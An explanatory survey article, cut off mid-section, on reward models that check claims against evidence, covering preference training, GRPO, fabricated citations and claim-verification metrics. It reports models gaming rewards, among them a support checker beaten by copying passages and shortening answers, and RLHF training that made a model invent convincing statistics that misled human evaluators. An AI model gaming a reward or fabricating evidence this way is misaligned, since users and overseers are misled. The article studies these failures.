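# Reward models that check whether specific claims are supported by evidence

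## What a grounding-aware reward is

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue passages from a very large body of text. In post-training, developers have it answer questions, give each answer a score called a reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With a grounding-aware reward, a person or a program compares the statements in an answer with a document, search results or a cited passage, and the score drops where this evidence does not support them. Researchers call this relation between an answer and its evidence "grounding".

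With an ordinary reward, a judge who sees only a question and an answer cannot tell an invented date from a real one without already knowing the date, and language models readily invent dates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

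### One question, three answers

Imagine a lighthouse at a place called Carrow Head. Someone asks a model in what year it was first lit. The only page that a search turns up dates the first lighting to "the 1880s". The keeper's log, which nobody has put online, has 1887. Here are three possible answers:

- "The Carrow Head lighthouse was first lit in 1884."
- "It was first lit in the 1880s."
- "I don't know when it was first lit."

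A judge of style who reads only the answers will probably rank "1884" first, because it is direct and as precise as the question asked for. "The 1880s" looks a little evasive, and "I don't know" comes last. An examiner with the key "1887" is not much better, because he would mark "the 1880s" wrong although it is true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) point out in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* that standard tests have this problem because they compare an answer with reference answers at a single level of detail. Right-or-wrong marking also scores a wrong guess no lower than a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that models trained towards such tests learn to bluff, and that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "Sometime in autumn" would have been safer.

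A judge with the page open will rank "the 1880s" first, but where it ranks "1884" and "I don't know" depends on what it checks for. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) ranks a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error, which puts "1884" last. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes stricter rewards that penalise unsupported content but not missing content, so "I don't know" scores as well as "the 1880s". The automatic judge in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) looks only for contradictions, so it would not reject "1884", which falls within the 1880s.

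### How a reward changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy. For a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and training changes these probabilities. People find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, so developers commonly collect preference pairs, in which one answer is marked as better than the other, and fit a second model to them. This reward model gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of one answer being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, either answer is equally likely to be preferred, and if they differ by 2, the higher-scoring answer is preferred about 88% of the time. In other systems, a program that checks evidence provides the score directly.

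Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence). It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it. A reward model is accurate only on the sort of answers it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

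$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the untrained model names an exact year 80% of the time, says "the 1880s" 15% of the time and declines to answer 5% of the time. The reward is 1 for "the 1880s" and 0 for everything else. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of "the 1880s" rises to about 32%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to more than 99.9%. Because the formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero however high its reward.

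Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula backwards. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can write the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the question and cancels when two answers to it are compared. That removes the need for a separate reward model. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the training loss is

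$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a gap in scores into a probability. Each step makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, and the push is stronger for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The algorithm is indifferent to who chose the winner. A judge of style labels 1884 as the winner over "the 1880s", a judge with the page reverses the label, and everything after that is the same.

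DPO usually works from a fixed set of pairs. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, has the policy write new answers throughout training. For each question it samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them all, and converts each score into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

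Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on the size of each update and a KL penalty as before. Suppose the policy answers the lighthouse question eight times, inventing a year five times, replying "the 1880s" twice and "I don't know" once. If only a supported claim gets a point, the mean reward is 0.25. The two decade answers then get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including the honest "I don't know", get −0.58. If a judge of style instead gives the point to any definite year, the five invented years get +0.77 and the other three answers get −1.29.

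In its basic form, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, so training can discourage accurate sentences because of a single invented year in a long answer, or reinforce the invented year along with them. The training signal also comes entirely from differences within the group of answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group whose answers all score the same contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of them are wrong.

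The KL penalty in such runs is often small. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, and Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for the larger of their two models. At values like these, the ideal policy in the formula above would produce almost only top-scoring answers, so the real policy stays near its starting point partly because training stops early. Chen and colleagues stopped a run once the score on any test of general ability had dropped by more than 10%.

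A policy can also hack its reward, raising its score while getting worse at what the score is supposed to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) traces reward hacking to "omissions or artifacts" in the measured objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that when an evaluator judges style and rewards only what looks logical, a confident fake explanation works better than admitting uncertainty. Judges that check sources can be hacked too. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained models with GRPO against an automatic support checker. The reward climbed to 98.9, close to its ceiling, while the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, the share of text copied from the passages nearly doubled, and exact-match accuracy fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Adding a KL penalty, which limits how far a policy moves whether or not the move is an improvement, held copying at its original level, but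 the answers grew shorter and emptier and refusals rose.

### True, supported, cited, known

Writers on this subject use "factual", "faithful" and "correct" loosely, and four different properties hide behind the words.

A claim is supported if the available evidence backs it, whether or not the claim is true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test for support by asking whether an ordinary hearer would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. The test allows some inference. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, though it doesn't state his age. The test deliberately doesn't assess whether P is right.

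A claim is correctly cited if the specific passage the answer cites supports it. It is much harder to establish whether the model knows a claim. One older convention credits a model with a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __", but *Defining Knowledge* (2024) objects that the same model may fail on a paraphrase. A practical substitute is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and check whether its answers agree. Ellinger and Groh sample 20 answers and take the most precise value that at least 16 of them share.

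An answer can be supported by a source and still be false. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers with a verbatim quotation from a web page. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked this as supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, one version of the system was plausible and supported 59.3% of the time, but truthful and informative only 22.2% of the time. Part of the problem is that hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so there is nothing to quote in support of the true answer. An answer can also be true but unsupported, as in the Carrow Head example, where the one available page does not support the correct date of 1887.

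A correct citation doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, because the cited document may be wrong. Annotators for *ExpertQA* (2023) were explicitly told to judge whether the evidence entails the claim, even when it comes from an unreliable source. A true claim can also have a bad citation. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that correctly names Berlin as Germany's capital but cites a document about Berlin's night-life. If another retrieved document does name the capital, the claim is supported even though the citation is bad.

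A true answer is not always knowledge, since it may be a lucky guess. Ellinger and Groh warn that models can repeat false associations confidently and consistently, and a test of agreement would count those as knowledge. A model may also encode facts that its outputs don't state. Across three models, *Inside-Out* (2025) found that scores computed from a model's internal states identified correct answers better than anything measurable from its outputs, with an average relative improvement of 40%.

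In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) separated support from prior knowledge by editing the evidence. They found a value that appeared both in a model's answer and in the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model then gives the false value, its claim is supported by the passages but conflicts with what it had learned. If it repeats the original value, it is relying on what it had learned, and the passages contradict its claim. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model tested instead reported the value in the passage, added the one it had learned, and flagged the source as probably wrong.

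A citation can be correct even when the model did not use the cited document to produce its answer. For example, a model can produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and up to 57% of citations in their experiment were of this sort. A reader who checks such a citation will find no error, and a reward that tests only for support will give the answer a full score.

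### Detail that outruns the evidence

The 1884 answer is an example of unsupported specificity: detail such as a date, number, name or citation that goes beyond what the available evidence backs. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, call the same fault overcommitment, and illustrate it with an agreement that the evidence places in Geneva, to which a draft answer adds a year found in no source. GopherCite supplies a real case. Asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", it replied "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lyrics that contain no date. Raters judged the answer plausible and unsupported. (17 March 1977 was a Thursday.)

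Unsupported detail differs from plain error in two ways. First, the detail may be true. If the model had guessed 1887, it would have been right, but the answer would have had no more support than before. Second, when the detail is false, a less specific version of the claim may still be acceptable. Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958. Each full date is wrong, but the year is right. As the same paper observes, people adjust how specific they are without thinking. They will give a son's full date of birth, perhaps only the decade for a celebrity, and for a stranger they say they don't know.

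A specific claim implies a more general one, but not the reverse. *HoVer* (2020), in its instructions for writing more general claims, gives the example that a claim about 1963 implies the corresponding claim about the 1960s. Evidence for the year therefore supports the decade, but evidence for the decade does not establish the year. So the repair for unsupported specificity is often backoff, which means replacing the precise claim with a vaguer one that the evidence does support. If the model had dated the lighthouse to 1925, backoff would help very little, because the vaguer claim, "some time in the last two centuries", is true but nearly useless.

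The boundary is still a matter of degree, because almost any false statement becomes true if you make it general enough. Yona and colleagues discount answers that anyone could produce from the wording of the question alone, such as "Earth" for where an actress was born. That seems a sensible minimum, but it doesn't settle how vague an answer can be and still be worth giving.

### Where a check can enter training

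A reward can include a check on evidence in four ways. With preference labels, whoever compares two answers sees the evidence first, as GopherCite's raters did, and their choice is used in training. With claim counts, a verifier (usually a language model with retrieved documents) checks each claim in an answer, and the reward rises with the share or number that pass, as in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). With whole-answer verdicts, the verifier reads the complete answer once and returns a pass or a fail, as in Chen and colleagues' scheme. With citation checks, the reward depends on whether the cited passage supports the statement or, in methods such as SelfCite, on how much less likely the statement becomes when the passage is removed.

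## Whether ordinary preference training favours unsupported detail

Checking evidence takes more work than asking someone which of two answers looks better. The usual argument for doing it is that judges who don't check will prefer answers with invented details, such as a made-up year, so a model trained on their choices learns to invent them. This argument combines the claims that people overlook invented details, that reward models prefer answers containing them, and that this preference is why trained models fabricate. The evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the last.

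### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, on whatever criteria they liked. A second group marked ten types of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

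The researchers then varied the tone with a hidden instruction that told the models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive outputs, although the researchers found the most there. Crowdworkers reported errors in 2.2% of assertive outputs, 4.3% of outputs with no instruction about tone, and 7.1% of cautious ones. The researchers' corresponding figures were 24.6%, 20.3% and 12.5%.

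Hosking and colleagues' subset had only 300 outputs, and they were testing their own hypothesis. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. Assertiveness correlated strongly with rated quality (0.68), but the researchers could not tell which caused which. The models are long obsolete, though this matters less because the finding is about people. A bigger limitation is that an answer can be assertive without being specific, as in "It was certainly the 1880s". The experiment therefore shows that a confident tone hides errors, but not that invented detail earns a higher rating.

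Errors that judges miss do more harm if a model learns to exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward imitates people's judgments. Their model, Llama-2-7B, had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models, and another with a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments of this kind. Thirty-five evaluators then judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each.

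With the Chatbot Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 points while accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. With the other reward model, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a parallel programming experiment, which rewarded code for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

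The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. When the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals, it gave dollar figures for the benefit to the British and American economies. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

To see whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues ran the training again with a reward for being right. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. This is good evidence that the flawed reward made the model more persuasive when wrong. It is weaker evidence about how often models invent things. According to the paper's list of training inputs, the model saw the question and the two answers but not the passage, so it had little to quote honestly. (The paper also describes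 arguments that quote selectively from the passage, which is hard to square with that list.)

### Reward models also over-prefer vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of detail directly, which neither of those experiments did. Their result is evidence against the usual argument. For 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to be broad and general, then rewrite the broad version to be precise and concrete at about the same length. Four openly available reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time. Three human judges chose it much less often, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Three commercial models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

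Training a policy against these reward models would somewhat encourage vague statements rather than invented details such as a year. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to falsify. The preference for vagueness is fairly easy to train out. When the researchers added 1,000 training pairs in which a vague answer loses, disagreement with people fell by about 23 points.

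In this experiment, though, the instruction for writing a "vague" answer was to touch briefly on many aspects of a topic. The paper's example gives a phrase each to data, methods, evaluation, applications and challenges. This is quite different from replacing "1884" with "the 1880s", so the experiment provides little evidence about backoff. The same reward models also chose the longer version of an answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. In the paper's example of a lengthened answer, "reduces stress" becomes "notable reductions in cortisol levels", and the answer specifies 30 minutes of exercise a day. Perhaps these reward models favour any answer that looks comprehensive, whether it adds generalities or specific details.

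The human judgments are also an imperfect standard. The researchers did the judging themselves because the questions needed expertise, and they do not describe fact-checking the precise versions. GPT-4o had no source when it added the precise detail, so some of the detail the judges preferred may have been unsupported.

### Fake citations before and after post-training

Citations allow a more direct test, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports four experiments, with the hypotheses and most of the rules for interpreting the results registered before any model was queried. The 900 questions cover American federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third are about well-known works, a third about real but obscure ones (cited between 2 and 49 times), and a third about works that don't exist, for which any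 citation given is fake.

The models came from three openly available families, OLMo 2 and two sizes of Tülu 3. Each family has four checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages of training: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning (in which the model imitates example answers), after DPO on preference pairs, and at the final release. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricating if it had at least one fake citation, so an answer with no citations counted as clean.

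The estimated fabrication rate on the obscure questions rose from 4.8% in base checkpoints to 56.7% in final ones, and it also rose steeply on the other questions. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preferences or reward. For instance, the smaller Tülu model fabricated in 9% of all its answers as a base model, 36% after fine-tuning, 51% after DPO and 53% in the released version. Across the three families, the DPO stage added 12 to 16 percentage points, and the last stage added almost nothing.

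The base checkpoints fabricated fewer citations mainly because they hardly cited anything. Only 5.3% of the OLMo base model's answers contained a citation, against 76.3% for the final model. Dividing the fabrication rates by these shares gives the proportion of citing answers that contained a fake citation. For OLMo, this was about 62% at base and about 63% at release. For the larger Tülu model it was about 48% at both stages, while for the smaller one it rose from about 44% to 65%. The comparison is rough, since a base model may cite on an unusual selection of questions. Still, in two of the three families, post-training seems mainly to have made the models cite more, with little change in how often citing answers contained a fake.

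A second experiment kept each model fixed and changed the prompt. Asking for at least two academic citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained checkpoints and reduced it in base checkpoints, which mostly stopped citing. These two changes differed by 47.8 points, the study's main result.

The size of the effect depends on the method used to identify fake citations. Under the registered procedure, a program looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web search re-examined those the program had not confirmed. A hand check then found that 8 of 20 citations confirmed by the program were fake. Naboulsi had the language model re-examine 6,852 more and reported both sets of results.

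| Share of answers with a fake citation | Registered procedure | Corrected procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoints, plain question | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Base checkpoints, citations requested | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained checkpoints, plain question | 31.7% | 34.2% |
| Post-trained checkpoints, citations requested | 57.2% | 73.7% |
| Gap between the two changes | 33.5 points | 47.8 points |

Asking for citations might have increased fabrication only by making answers longer, since a longer answer has more room for citations. Naboulsi tested this with a control prompt that asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources. Post-trained checkpoints fabricated more when asked for citations than when asked for length, by 28.4 points on the corrected procedure and 12.6 on the registered one. Both differences are well above the 5-point threshold set in advance for attributing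 the increase to the request for citations.

Adding three more checkpoints reduced the headline gap to 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained models hardly changed. One new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, also rose when asked for citations, from 47.8% to 71.7%, so the fall in base models does not occur in all of them.

The third experiment examined the internal states of the smaller Tülu model. A classifier trained on those states to tell true statements from false ones did no better than chance at telling real citations from fake ones. A classifier trained on citations scored 0.886 on new questions (0.5 is chance). The model's internal states therefore differ between real and fake citations, but this doesn't establish that the model knows which are which.

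Naboulsi built a preference model that saw only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. It was trained on Tülu answers, half of them from post-trained models, and then used to compare answers from the base and final OLMo models. It chose the final model's answer 85.8% of the time, but only 51.6% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations, so its preference depended almost entirely on that number. The paper doesn't mention using human ratings to train it. A judge that counted citations would therefore favour the model that fabricates more, but the experiment didn't test whether real reward models count them.

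All the absolute rates are rough. In a hand check, about a fifth of the "fabricated" verdicts were wrong, and Naboulsi was the only labeller. The study tested models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and no closed commercial models.

### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had registered a more specific prediction than a general rise in fabrication. If training rewards answers that look sourced, fabrication should rise most on questions about obscure works, where a real source exists and a fake one is most plausible. If models fabricate only because they can't recall a reference, they should behave much the same on obscure works as on works that don't exist, because they are unlikely to remember the right reference in the first case and there is none to remember in the second.

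The odds of fabrication did not grow detectably faster on obscure questions than on well-known ones. With twelve checkpoints, the factor by which the odds grew from one stage to the next was 1.09 times as large on obscure questions (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). This null result was weak by itself, because the design had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance rose to 83% and the estimate fell to 0.93 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.01), so if anything, fabrication rose slightly less on the obscure questions.

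This failed prediction should count against the reward explanation about as much as the large gap between prompts counts for it, because the prediction was the part of the study designed to distinguish incentive from inability. It may have been the wrong prediction to make. A judge who never looks up citations can't tell an obscure question from a famous one, so would reward citations everywhere, which should lead to a broad rise. But nobody registered that prediction in advance, and we would also expect a broad rise without any reward for faking.

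### Following instructions, or following the reward

Fine-tuning teaches a model to do what the user asks. A model that is asked for two citations but cannot look anything up may write two strings that look like citations, because that is the closest it can get to complying. This would explain why most of the rise in fabrication comes at supervised fine-tuning, and why asking for citations increases fabrication more than asking for length. It also fits the drop in fabrication when the prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Averaged over the twelve original checkpoints, the rate fell from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure questions and from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable ones. Naboulsi accepts that the length control rules out verbosity but not compliance as the cause, and that only an experiment that changes the reward could test this conclusively.

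Such an experiment could start with three copies of one fine-tuned checkpoint and train them on the same questions with the same algorithm. The judge would see the first copy's citations but be unable to check them, see the second copy's answers with the citations removed, and look up each of the third copy's citations. If rewarding unchecked citations causes fabrication, the first copy should fabricate more than the second in response to the same requests, and the third should fabricate least. If compliance is the whole explanation, the first two should fabricate about equally. The researchers would also have to count real citations, since a copy could fabricate less simply by citing less.

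The closest existing result comes from the second training run by Wen and colleagues. Changing the reward changed the model's behaviour, but they measured how many wrong answers evaluators accepted, not how many facts the model made up. In another experiment, described with the all-or-nothing rewards below, training on a general judge's score raised hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also argue that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing over leaving an answer blank.

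The two explanations also overlap. A judge who marks down an answer for lacking the citations the user asked for is rewarding compliance, but if the judge doesn't look up the citations, fake ones earn the same credit as real ones. The habit of faking citations is already strong at the fine-tuning stage, where there is no such judge. But even if preference training did nothing to create that habit, a reward that scores real and fake citations alike doesn't discourage it.

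## How a claim is checked against a source

A reward can discourage invented details only if a verifier can distinguish them from real ones. A long answer mixes the two, often within one sentence, so most verifiers first split the answer into individual claims.

### One biography, step by step

Imagine that someone asks a model for a biography of Edith Marrack, an early keeper of the Carrow Head lighthouse, and gets this reply:

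"Edith Marrack was born in Falmouth in 1861. She became keeper of the Carrow Head lighthouse in 1889 and won a medal for rescuing six sailors. No braver keeper ever lived."

A language model first extracts the claims, replacing each "she" with the name so that every claim makes sense alone. It finds six: Marrack was born in Falmouth, Marrack was born in 1861, Marrack kept the lighthouse, Marrack started keeping the lighthouse in 1889, Marrack won a medal for rescuing sailors, and Marrack's rescue saved six sailors. It drops the last sentence, which is an opinion that no search could verify.

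The verifier then searches for each claim. Suppose it finds two useful pages. A local-history page gives Marrack's birthplace, birth year and job, and a newspaper report mentions the medal and gives the number of sailors as four. The verifier marks four claims as supported and one, the six sailors, as contradicted. Neither page has evidence about the claim that she started in 1889. That claim is true, but the keeper's log that records it is still not online.

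The last step turns these verdicts into a score. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support, its factual precision is $P = S/T$, here 4/6 or 0.67. Precision takes no account of how much an answer tells the reader, so evaluators often combine it with recall at $K$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims they consider enough:

$$R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}.$$

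The second formula is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. With $K = 8$, four possible biographies of Marrack compare like this:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 8 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biography above | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| A biography twice as long | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
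| The same, plus four inventions | 16 | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Nobody knows how many facts a biography of Marrack should contain, so $K$ is set by convention. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes it as the median number of supported claims, which is a lower number. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored the same set of biographies with several values of $K$, the average F1 fell from 0.442 at $K = 5$ to 0.331 at $K = 29$.

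### How the designs developed

In the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) scheme of Rashkin and colleagues, human annotators apply the "According to P, s" test. An annotator first decides whether a sentence is understandable in its context, and only then whether the source supports it. The annotator uses the context to work out details such as whom "he" refers to. Some judgments also need outside knowledge. For example, a source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes only if the reader knows that these films make up the trilogy.

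Under AIS, one unsupported detail fails a whole sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and it instead checks "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Freelancers checked generated biographies of 183 people against English Wikipedia. The share of supported facts was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. This score leaves out people for whom the system declined to answer, so abstaining doesn't lower it, whereas F1@K gives an abstention zero.

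The freelancers could also label a fact irrelevant, which counted against the score. In the automatic version of FActScore, a language model labels each fact only as true or false, given passages from Wikipedia, so a true fact about the wrong subject counts toward the score.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to rewrite vague references and remove irrelevant claims. They also introduced the F1@K metric. Song and colleagues found that SAFE still extracted almost everything, including "3.2 is a number". It split one statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Trivial claims like these count as much as difficult ones. The relevance step also removed some claims that were worth checking.

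VeriScore, which Song and colleagues built in response, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons, but they had been instructed to look for verifiable claims, which is what VeriScore is designed to extract.

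Keeping the details together makes claims longer and harder to confirm. VeriScore rejected "Japanese people encountered tigers in the form of stuffed animals before the Meiji era" because none of the search results mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers. Extraction is also unreliable. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore counted bare song titles as supported claims and counted "was a community leader" twice for the same woman. When they ran it twice on the same answers, it produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them, so the same answer can get a different reward when it is scored again.

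### Checking citations

None of these systems needs the answer to cite anything. Where it does, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, measure two things. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. Both rely on a model trained to decide whether one text entails another. Write $\phi(p, s) = 1$ if passage $p$ entails statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. A statement $s$ with the set of citations $C$ has a recall of 1 if $C$ is not empty and

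$$\phi(\mathrm{concat}(C), s) = 1,$$

where "concat" joins the passages together. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support it without $c$:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C \setminus \{c\}), s) = 1.$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant.

In this example paragraph, letters stand for the cited pages: "The Carrow Head lighthouse was first lit in the 1880s (A). Edith Marrack, a keeper from Falmouth, won a medal for a rescue (B, C, D). She started in 1889 (B). She retired in 1911." Page A dates the first lighting to the 1880s, B is a local-history page, C is a newspaper report, and D is a table of tides.

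Page A supports the first statement. The second needs both B and C, because only B mentions Falmouth and only C mentions the medal. Page D adds nothing. The third statement fails because B doesn't give a starting date, and the fourth fails because it has no citation. Two of the four statements pass, so citation recall is 0.5. Three of the five citations count (A, the first B, and C), so citation precision is 0.6.

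Gao and colleagues report that these automatic verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. They also tested the shortcut of copying out the top search result and citing it. This got almost perfect citation scores, and only their separate measure of fluency detected the shortcut.

### Supported, contradicted, or in the cited page

A verifier can ask whether the evidence supports a claim, whether it contradicts the claim, or whether the cited page contains it. The verdicts often differ:

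| Claim and citation | Do the search results support it? | Do they contradict it? | Is it in the cited page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Falmouth, citing the local-history page | Yes | No | Yes |
| Born in Falmouth, citing the tide table | Yes | No | No |
| Started in 1889, citing the local-history page | No | No | No |
| Rescued six sailors, citing the newspaper | No | Yes | No |

The claim about 1889 is true, but the log that supports it is not online. A reward for supported claims scores it the same as a false claim. A reward that penalises only contradictions accepts it, but also accepts any other starting date that no page contradicts. A citation check rejects it until the log is available online.

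Search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for 42%. A reward model that accepted only supported claims would have rejected 45% of the 320, compared with about 3% for one that rejected only contradicted claims. Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" in their metric, VeriScore, because contradictions were so rare and language models did worse when choosing among three labels. An "unsupported" label therefore doesn't show whether the search results contradicted the claim or were inconclusive.

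Language models acting as judges can fail to accept true claims that come without a source. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two small models judged true facts that were new to them. Neither accepted any without a source, but with one attached, one model accepted 99% and the other 65%. Their earlier training also affected their judgments. When a trusted source contradicted what they had learned, they accepted the correction only 30% and 40% of the time, even though their instructions described the source as correct.

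Some verifiers have "not enough information" as a third label, but models use it inconsistently. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers to search for evidence before choosing a label, and found that larger models tended to avoid "not enough information". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports the opposite problem in ten judges from eight model families, all of which abstained on some claims even though the evidence was enough to decide them.

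Checking the cited passages reveals unsupported statements that checking the answer alone misses. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each statement as its citation. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, close to the 40.4% when ChatGPT was given passages to answer from. But citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when it was given passages.

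### How often verifiers are wrong

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations. The pairs came from a single report on 25 topics, with errors planted in about 60% of its claims. One altered claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a calculus textbook that defines it as infinite. A verifier should mark that source as relevant and the claim as unsupported. Six language models proposed the correct labels, and a human reviewed every label.

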